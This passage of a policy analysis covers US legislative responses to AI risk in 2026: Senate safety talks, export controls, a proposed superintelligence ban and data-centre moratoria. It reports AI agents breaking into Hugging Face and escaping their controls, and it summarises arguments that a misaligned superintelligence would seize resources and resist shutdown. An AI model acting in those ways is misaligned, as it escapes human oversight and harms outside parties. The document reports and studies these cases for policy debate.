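Opponents attacked the bill for other reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also expected companies to do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety. The first objection is strong for an attack that lasts hours, but weaker when a developer keeps running a system it knows is dangerous, perhaps because switching it off would be expensive. The bill's penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order seems aimed at that situation. The second objection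 would apply to almost any minimum standard, including those for cars and aircraft.

Two less prominent bills would have dealt more directly with the attack. Hawley's AI Agent Accountability Act, written with Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the developers and operators of agents over hacking. Unlike a prosecution for hacking, a lawsuit for damages need not require proof of intent, although it could start only after the harm had occurred.

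### From momentum to a standstill in the Senate

On 10 September the prospects for a law looked good. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited people who called the bill by Klobuchar, Thune and Ted Cruz the only viable option before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it the following week. Thune controlled the Senate's schedule and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, so the two Republicans best placed to block the bill were helping to write it. OpenAI had also emailed congressional offices the day before, asking them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to LaCasse. The industry resistance that Wilson's theory predicts therefore cannot fully explain what followed. (OpenAI may also have hoped that a federal law would replace the state ones.)

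LaCasse's sources said the main motive for the bill was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction. He resigned nearly two months after the attack on Hugging Face. Cruz had cancelled a committee markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Alarm among people who worked on AI therefore seems to have moved senators more than the attack did, which resembles the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe. A cascade can fade without new events to sustain it, and the senators had little time.

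The negotiators had not agreed on how strict the bill should be. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The draft would have created a duty of care, requiring developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have to block a release. Cruz described the subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which appears to leave out an agent that escapes its developer. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

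The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, and the senators could not settle that issue without also agreeing on how strong the federal duty would be. Democrats might have given up California's law for a federal one that could stop a dangerous release, but not for a vague duty with voluntary tests. A stronger federal law was a problem for Republicans because companies would gain less from having it replace state laws.

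Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations, although the committee would have to approve the bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* on 11 September that Cantwell had made her concerns public. Four days later she told the Senate that her colleagues should stop "saying the industry can do what it wants" and require independent testing. She opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. With 53 seats, Republicans needed at least seven Democrats to end a filibuster, and would have struggled to find them if Cantwell led the opposition.

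Committee jurisdiction also complicated what Stan describes as the main fight, over who would run the safety tests. The Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department office that already runs voluntary tests of AI models, but Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to run the safety tests. Trahan argued for the Commerce Department because its work would be "out in the open" and not hidden inside the national security agencies. That is a reasonable argument about accountability, but the choice of department also determines which members of Congress will supervise the work and call the hearings.

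The calendar made compromise less attractive. According to Solender, House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ended after the election, so no bill could have reached President Trump before the election, however fast the Senate moved. A senator who gave way on preemption in September would have annoyed supporters just before an election without getting a law passed.

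By this time, Trump had also come out against regulation. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The next day Johnson said that AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", and warned that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its lead over China. Thom Tillis called for "a kind of Manhattan Project" on self-regulation. He had also rejected the word "hoax", but he was retiring, so he could contradict the President more safely than most Republicans could. Even Thune, who still considered the bill the right approach, said only that he would see whether it "gets any traction".

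Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported on 16 September that Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to ask the Senate to pass a narrower bill by unanimous consent. It would require a kill switch controlled by the companies, not the government. Unanimous consent avoids a committee vote and a long debate, but a single senator can block it. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the weeks after it too.

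On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and blamed the lack of a bipartisan agreement.

Preemption, the strength of the duty and Trump's opposition probably mattered more than lack of time, though the election also gave Democrats a reason to wait for their new majorities. The senators could have returned to the bill in November, but by then Cruz was talking about finding common ground in the next Congress. California's governor had signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the bills on outside assessors and auditors, by 10 September. Both were under consideration before July, so their passage is little evidence of the attack's effect, but it does show how much easier it was to pass such a law in California.

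### The voluntary White House accord

On the day the senators confirmed the standstill, six executives signed an accord with Trump at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. They agreed, among other things, that internal and external auditors should assess safety. The Associated Press reports that the accord consisted largely of voluntary measures but did not rule out later regulation.

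The Senate talks had already stalled before the accord, so it did not cause the standstill. But Johnson had said two weeks earlier that he and Trump were summoning AI executives to Washington, so Republican senators knew during the talks that the White House was dealing with the companies directly. That gave them another reason to hold back, and the accord later gave opponents of binding rules something to cite.

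The accord could still prepare the way for legislation, as Tillis had proposed. Cambridge similarly based a law on the NIH guidelines in 1977. The FRONTIER Act and Illinois law already include independent audits, so Congress would not need to invent a way to enforce that part of the accord.

The recombinant DNA guidelines are also a warning, because they made it easier for Congress to drop its bills. The accord has no sanctions, so it should be a less satisfying substitute for legislation than the guidelines were. By December, the Democrats who were about to take over Congress did not regard the accord as a substitute. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts argued that Huang's conduct over chip sales to China proved that technology executives could not police themselves.

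### What the November elections changed

On 3 November Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, including independents who sit with them. From January they will be able to choose the committee chairs, decide which bills reach the floor and issue subpoenas. Exit polls suggested that AI and data centres had mattered to many voters, but did not show what those voters wanted done. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, worried that his party faced "a perception that we haven't done anything" on AI since it convened technology leaders in 2023, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

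The new Democratic majorities cannot pass a law without Republican votes. They need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republicans in the House. These figures assume that every Democrat votes for the bill, which is optimistic because the party has not agreed on what it wants.

The election affected the bargaining over the FRONTIER Act. The original act would have barred states for three years from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal laws. Many Democrats disliked this from the start. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*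 (Hendrix, 2026) reports that when Obernolte and Trahan published the June draft, Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI replied that it could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version, which would override state laws only if they were weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues write that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

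Her change makes sense in the House, where Democrats will no longer need Republican votes. It may make a law less likely, because a bill still needs Republican votes in the Senate, and Republicans have now lost the main thing they were getting in return. The industry values preemption highly. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a trade association's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI use, so the figure is better evidence of what the industry wants than of what preemption would be worth. Trahan may also be opening with a strong demand that she expects to soften.

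House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. He wanted to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before January and argued that Congress could do so in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. He was also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would leave states free to go further. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a package that included it. He and Trahan had split their 269-page draft into separate bills because a single bill might have gone to as many as eight House committees. The science committee approved the bills it received in the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

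### The dispute over a select committee

Those eight committees are the main argument for a select committee, a temporary one devoted to a single subject. Lieu and Bill Foster wanted one in the House with subpoena power. In the Senate, Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to both candidates for Democratic leader. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, supported a joint committee of both chambers. Such a committee would give members who understand AI a place to work on it, even if their other committees are unrelated.

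Most of the resistance came from legislators who would lose influence. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a select committee to protect their own jurisdictions. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Cruz said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense". Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader and probably the next Speaker, had been open to a select committee before the election. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Schumer had not said whether he supported a select committee.

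The committee leaders have practical as well as selfish reasons for their position. A select committee starts without experienced staff, and many can investigate but cannot send a bill to the floor, including the House committee on China that discussed loss of control in 2025. A new committee without that power might hold memorable hearings but produce no law. The House can grant the power, as it did in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September, when a select committee combined the work of a dozen standing committees into the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security. National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) predicts that the House will settle such questions in the rules it adopts in January.

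On 4 December the Associated Press reported that Congress still had no consensus on the core of a safety law, preemption or a new Senate committee. The leading proposals included federal standards, independent evaluation of frontier models and compulsory incident reports. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence was also before Congress. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and state laws were putting pressure on Congress.

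### Why chip exports moved faster

Restrictions on selling AI chips to China gained support much faster. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. According to Lau and colleagues, Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. Licensing records released that month showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by May.

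Jeffries called for "ironclad export control" legislation in the annual defence bill (Parks, 2026, *Jeffries wants NDAA to include ‘ironclad export control’ with Jensen Huang back*), and Johnson also supported adding restrictions. One candidate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and giving Chinese users remote access to them. The leaders of both parties in the House therefore backed new chip restrictions in principle within about a month of the first report, but more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, they had not agreed even on whether Congress should regulate frontier models. However, the chip restrictions were still only proposals at the start of December, and Congress had been considering some of the bills since 2025, well before the scandal.

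Trump's opposition cannot explain the difference by itself. Johnson sided with Trump on frontier models but supported restrictions that would limit the chip sales, even though Trump's administration had approved them and Trump had personally helped Huang return. Johnson was at least consistent about China. He opposed slowing American developers because it might help China, and he favoured restricting chips because it would hurt China.

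Legislators could also support export controls without deciding how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects superintelligence and someone who thinks it is science fiction can both want to keep advanced chips from the Chinese army. Export controls already exist, a federal department issues the licences, and there is no state law to override. Most of the direct cost would fall on a few companies, and the largest of them was in disgrace. The defence bill also offered a way around the usual obstacles, but an attempt to add preemption to it failed in 2025, so this route probably helps only when both parties already support a measure.

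On 9 November the Senate also voted 73 to 25 to advance an infrastructure permitting bill that would protect households against the cost of supplying electricity to data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Voters see their electricity bills every month, and they can easily picture a foreign rival. Loss of control is harder to picture because they have to imagine an American company failing to control its own product.

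A ban on selling chips to China can still reduce catastrophic risk. If Chinese developers fall further behind, American companies have less reason to hurry, and the US government can more easily slow them down if it wants to. But the ban is meant to suppress a competitor, and it puts no conditions on what American developers do with their own chips. No export control would have restrained the American company whose agents broke into Hugging Face.

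## Bills to ban superintelligence and moratoria on data centres

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) would make it a crime for American developers to build the most capable AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its model Astra, and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

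### What the bill would prohibit

Press accounts differ on which systems the bill would ban, mainly because the sponsors changed the definition between their first summary and the text they introduced. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced text is narrower. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks, so one that only equals people would no longer count.

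The bill also bans any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how well it does at other tasks. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives overthrowing the federal government as an example.

Casar gave a third definition in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, describing superintelligence as AI that people can no longer control or turn off. This is closer to what worries most supporters of a ban, but his bill defines it differently. The bill would ban a system that outperformed people at most tasks even if it reliably obeyed them.

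The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. According to Stan, it would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither condition has a deadline, so Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department, while a president who opposed the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue permissive rules. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, so a department under his control might end the pause as soon as it could.

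After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This licensing system would be stricter than the EU's AI Act, which lets developers release a model without prior approval.

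The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar presented this as a ban on systems with those traits. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes the last trait as a warning sign to watch for. The difference may be small in practice, because the department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

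Company decision-makers and some others who broke the law recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and assets involved. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls.

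### How it would apply to three systems

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is six times its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (word fragments) it learned from. By this estimate, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 operations, or 7% of the bill's threshold. The same formula gives about 2 × 10^24 operations for Evo 2, a scientific model that the Arc Institute and its partners trained on DNA sequences from a wide range of organisms.

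| System | Would the pause apply? | Does it beat people in most domains? | Does it have precursor characteristics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model such as Astra | Almost certainly | Arguable | Probably |
| Open model with 8 billion parameters | No | No | Possibly, since it can deceive people |
| Evo 2 | No | No | Possibly, if it helps design pathogens |

Whether Astra is already superintelligent under the bill depends on which humans it must outperform. The published definitions compare a system with "human" performance but don't specify whether that means an average adult, a competent professional or the best specialist in each field. Astra might outperform an average adult but probably not the best specialist in each field. A prosecutor could cite OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who according to Axios thought Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

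The pause does not cover the small open model, but almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one. Regulators would therefore have to distinguish a model that follows such an instruction from one that misleads its own operators. If they decided that a published model was dangerous, they would be unable to shut down the published copies, which was also a problem with SB 1047's shutdown duty.

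Evo 2 cannot hold a conversation or outperform people in most domains, but researchers have used models of this family to design new viruses that infect bacteria. The sponsors cite AI-made viruses as one of their reasons for the bill. Casar told reporters he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, but the same kind of model may help people make both vaccines and pathogens. His bill therefore has the problem that made the cloning bills so hard to write.

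### The case for a ban

The sponsors start from what developers admit. Sanders argues that if the leaders of AI companies acknowledge that they are losing control of their systems, it is irresponsible to let them make those systems more powerful. In a statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar said that the average food truck faces more regulation than cutting-edge AI. He has a point about federal regulation, though California's law was already in force. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that the most likely result of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". People who sign against their employer's interest deserve some attention, though a few signatures don't show what most of their colleagues think.

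Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the fullest argument for banning superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing its goals directly, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a model trained this way to acquire goals that fit its training but differ from what its developers wanted. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception to avoid having children.

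The next step in the argument is instrumental convergence, which would give a superintelligent system with the wrong goals reason to take resources from people and stop them from switching it off. It would succeed because it would be better than people at planning, persuasion and technology. Finally, developers can test their control methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, so the methods must work the first time on a system that is strong enough to do so.

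The last step is the most persuasive, because it assumes nothing about an AI's goals. It applies Jonathan Wiener's point about catastrophes that happen only once. The claim that training will produce badly wrong goals is weaker. Critics answer that today's models mostly do what people ask, and that developers can use each generation to help supervise the next. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain of disaster than the evidence allows, but the case for a ban doesn't depend on their certainty. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10%, and expected ten years of research to reduce it substantially, could reasonably support a pause.

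### Objections and replies

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) criticizes the definition, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This seems right for the precursor characteristics. Supporters can reply that laws often rely on broad terms such as "reasonable care", which regulators and courts make precise over time, and that a recklessness standard protects people who make honest mistakes. That reply is more convincing for fines than for 20 years in prison, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids. The compute threshold is much easier to apply. A bill that relied on it alone would be almost as effective in the short run, since no developer is likely to build superintelligence soon with less computation than GPT-4 needed.

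A second objection is that development would move abroad. Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If only American companies paused, Chinese developers might therefore catch up in less than a year. They could take longer if they progress partly by copying American methods, since a pause would leave them less to copy.

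Casar's answer is to negotiate, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a ban has to be worldwide. They would put any cluster with more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 under international monitoring, and they accept that governments might have to use force against violators. Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, and they can find large data centres now. But they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so a treaty would need inspectors or monitoring devices on site. The bill directs officials to pursue such a treaty, but its domestic pause would begin whether or not China signed one.

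The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) calls a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine. If people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400, then building it raises their life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where p is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any p below about 97%.

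The comparison is between building superintelligence now and never building it, but most supporters of a pause want to build it later or at least keep the option open. A delay gives a very different result. About 7% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year pause. If the initial risk is 20%, the pause benefits the present population when it lowers the risk below about 14%, because 0.93 × 0.86 is roughly 0.80, the chance of survival without a pause. If the initial risk is 10%, the pause would have to lower it to about 3%. These calculations leave out future generations, and including them would make the case for caution much stronger. They also assume lifespans nobody has shown to be possible. Bostrom himself considers delays, and favours moving quickly to advanced systems and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

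Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread worry about AI, told the website UnHerd in November 2023 that alarm might now feed on itself and end in a permanent ban. He considered this unlikely, but thought it would be a tragedy if humanity never developed advanced AI. Kuran and Sunstein's theory of availability cascades describes how this could happen, but the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Three years later, after AI agents had attacked outside companies and researchers had predicted human extinction, the proposed ban on superintelligence had not received a committee vote.

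A later Congress could also repeal a "permanent" ban, though a treaty and a general stigma would be harder to undo. Bostrom's worry does apply to one omission in the bill. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a prohibition that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be safe, along with strong public support. Sanders and Casar's ban has no such condition. Its supporters would give up little now by adding one, and it would address the fear that society could never reverse the decision.

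The most awkward objection for supporters is that a pause might increase the risk. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that safety research needs advanced models to study, that careful developers would stop while careless ones continued, and that progress would jump when the pause ended. That jump could be large. Suppose that each year chips deliver 35% more computation per dollar and better methods triple the productivity of each operation. After three years, the same budget would buy about 66 times as much effective training.

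Under the same assumptions, the bill's fixed threshold would also become less effective over time. By the third year, a training run of just under 10^25 operations, which the pause would still allow, would achieve what had taken about 2.7 × 10^26 at the start. To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban research into more efficient methods, which is a far greater restriction on scientists than anything Sanders has proposed. A milder remedy would be to let the department lower the threshold during the pause and raise it gradually afterwards. Belrose's point about safety research is easier to answer, since a pause on training larger models need not stop anyone from studying existing ones.

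### Stopping data centres

Six months before the superintelligence bill, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, dated 25 March, would stop companies from building or upgrading them until Congress passes laws to protect workers, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity". It would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without similar laws.

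In *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, Noor describes two motives: the strain on energy supplies and the need for time to write strong federal rules. Catastrophic risk was also part of the argument, since the findings quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) include the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause and the 2025 statement by Hinton, Bengio and others.

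Tying the moratorium to legislation is clever because companies that would rather have no AI law can normally get their way by waiting. If they couldn't build data centres until Congress acted, they would have a strong reason to help write a law, much as Harvard began to want federal legislation after Cambridge halted its research. But the moratorium would first have to pass the Senate, which could not agree on milder rules.

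Local governments have had more success, because the politics of a data centre are the reverse of those that Wilson described for frontier models. The benefits go to users and shareholders across the world, while the neighbours get the noise, the power lines and perhaps a higher electricity bill. Those neighbours can easily identify one another and turn up at council meetings. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centres in August 2025 after residents objected to a secretive project near the city's drinking-water wells. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. About $18 billion of that was blocked and the rest was delayed.

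A state has more to lose from a moratorium. Maine's legislature passed one on large data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project planned for a former paper mill in the town of Jay. Like Newsom in California, she had local jobs to consider.

The complaints at local meetings are mostly about water, electricity, land and noise, so it would be a mistake to read these moratoria as votes about superintelligence. A company could resolve most of the complaints by paying for its own power and cooling its chips without drinking water, and it could then train any AI system it wanted. The November exit poll can't separate views on data centres from views on superintelligence.

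Even a national halt to data-centre construction would not prevent companies from training models well above the thresholds in current laws, because existing data centres are large enough. A training run of 10^26 operations would keep about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for 90 days, if each managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, those chips would draw about 45 megawatts. The largest existing data centres already use many times as much.

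A national moratorium would matter more for future models. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, while the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improved by about 40% a year. At those rates, training runs would grow about 20-fold in two years, but only about twofold if companies could install new chips but had no more power. If the moratorium also banned upgrades, as S. 4214 proposes, growth would have to come from longer runs or from capacity that now serves customers. Unlike a county moratorium, which mostly moves construction to another county, a national one could therefore slow training a great deal within two years, unless companies built abroad.

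### Barring children from companion chatbots

Legislators have also proposed bans in response to a harm with identifiable victims, children who hurt themselves after forming attachments to chatbots. Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to check users' ages. It would also criminalize offering minors a chatbot that encourages suicide or solicits sexual conduct from them.

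California considered both suppressing and regulating companion chatbots in the same autumn. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it, saying it might amount to a total ban for minors, since no developer can guarantee what a chatbot will say. He instead signed SB 243, which requires companies to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. He had similarly vetoed SB 1047 and later signed SB 53.

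The incentives are also easy to recognise, because parents testify, the victims are identifiable, and few legislators want to defend a company that sells AI companions to 13-year-olds. Bills against faked sexual images have the same political advantages. On 13 January 2026, the Senate passed a bill to let victims sue the people who make or spread such images, according to Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks federal AI bills.

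Chatbot laws do almost nothing directly about catastrophic risk. A model can pass every test for child safety and still help someone attack a power grid, and age checks are irrelevant to an agent that escapes during testing, before it has any users. The indirect effects are harder to judge. A ruling that a developer is liable for a chatbot's advice might make it easier to sue over other harms, and officials who enforce a chatbot law learn something about AI. On the other hand, legislators who ban AI girlfriends for teenagers can tell voters they have dealt with AI, even if they have done nothing about catastrophic risk.

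### Whether demands for a ban help milder rules

Campaigners sometimes defend an extreme demand by saying that it makes moderate ones look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. Radicals can also have the opposite effect, by discrediting everyone who shares their cause.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change (*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, 2022). Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, but the experimenters varied how radical another group in the same movement was. Those who read about a radical group supported the moderates more. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more.

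The second group's radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced the effect, but a radical agenda did not. Sanders used a conventional tactic, introducing a bill in the Senate, so the experiments give little support to the idea that a superintelligence ban will help moderate bills. They also measured the attitudes of people who had read about a movement for a few minutes, not the votes of senators who had heard from lobbyists.

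In a field study with similar results, Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. Overall support rose only slightly, from about 50% to 53%. The radicals again stood out for their tactics.

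An older experiment on bargaining is a better match for a radical agenda. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counselling young offenders. After the students refused, the experimenters asked them to take a group to the zoo for an afternoon. Half agreed, compared with 17% of students who heard only the second request. But when a different person made the smaller request, the advantage disappeared. People seem to respond to a concession, and only the person who made the first demand can concede. This fits California, where Scott Wiener sponsored both the strict SB 1047 and the mild SB 53, although the governor's expert report also helped the second bill. On this account, Sanders's bill would help most if Sanders himself later settled for audits, though a Senate negotiation is very different from asking students for a favour.

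The autumn of 2026 provides only weak evidence. Some events look like a positive flank effect. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up milder oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Possible presidential candidates also published their own AI plans. But the ten members cited agents that had escaped their controls, and the attacks and Jacob Coxon's resignation gave everyone else a reason to act even without Sanders's proposal.

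The evidence that the proposed ban hurt efforts to regulate AI is also weak. Mike Johnson warned against an "emergency moratorium" ten days after Sanders announced his bill, so the proposal may have given opponents of regulation something easier to attack than audits. But the Senate talks were gaining momentum a week after the announcement, and none of the senators involved is known to have blamed the proposed ban when the talks stalled.

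Sanders and Casar's bill could do more damage if its supporters refused anything weaker, as opponents of embryo research did over cloning. The two want it to be a top priority for the new Democratic majorities. Democrats hold 259 House seats and need 218 votes, so they could pass an audit law without Republican help even if they lost 41 of their members. The Progressive Caucus, which Casar chairs, has more than twice that many members, enough to block the law if Republicans also opposed it. So far its members have given no sign that they would vote against audits for the sake of a ban, and the bill's licensing rules suggest that its sponsors accept conditions for systems short of superintelligence.
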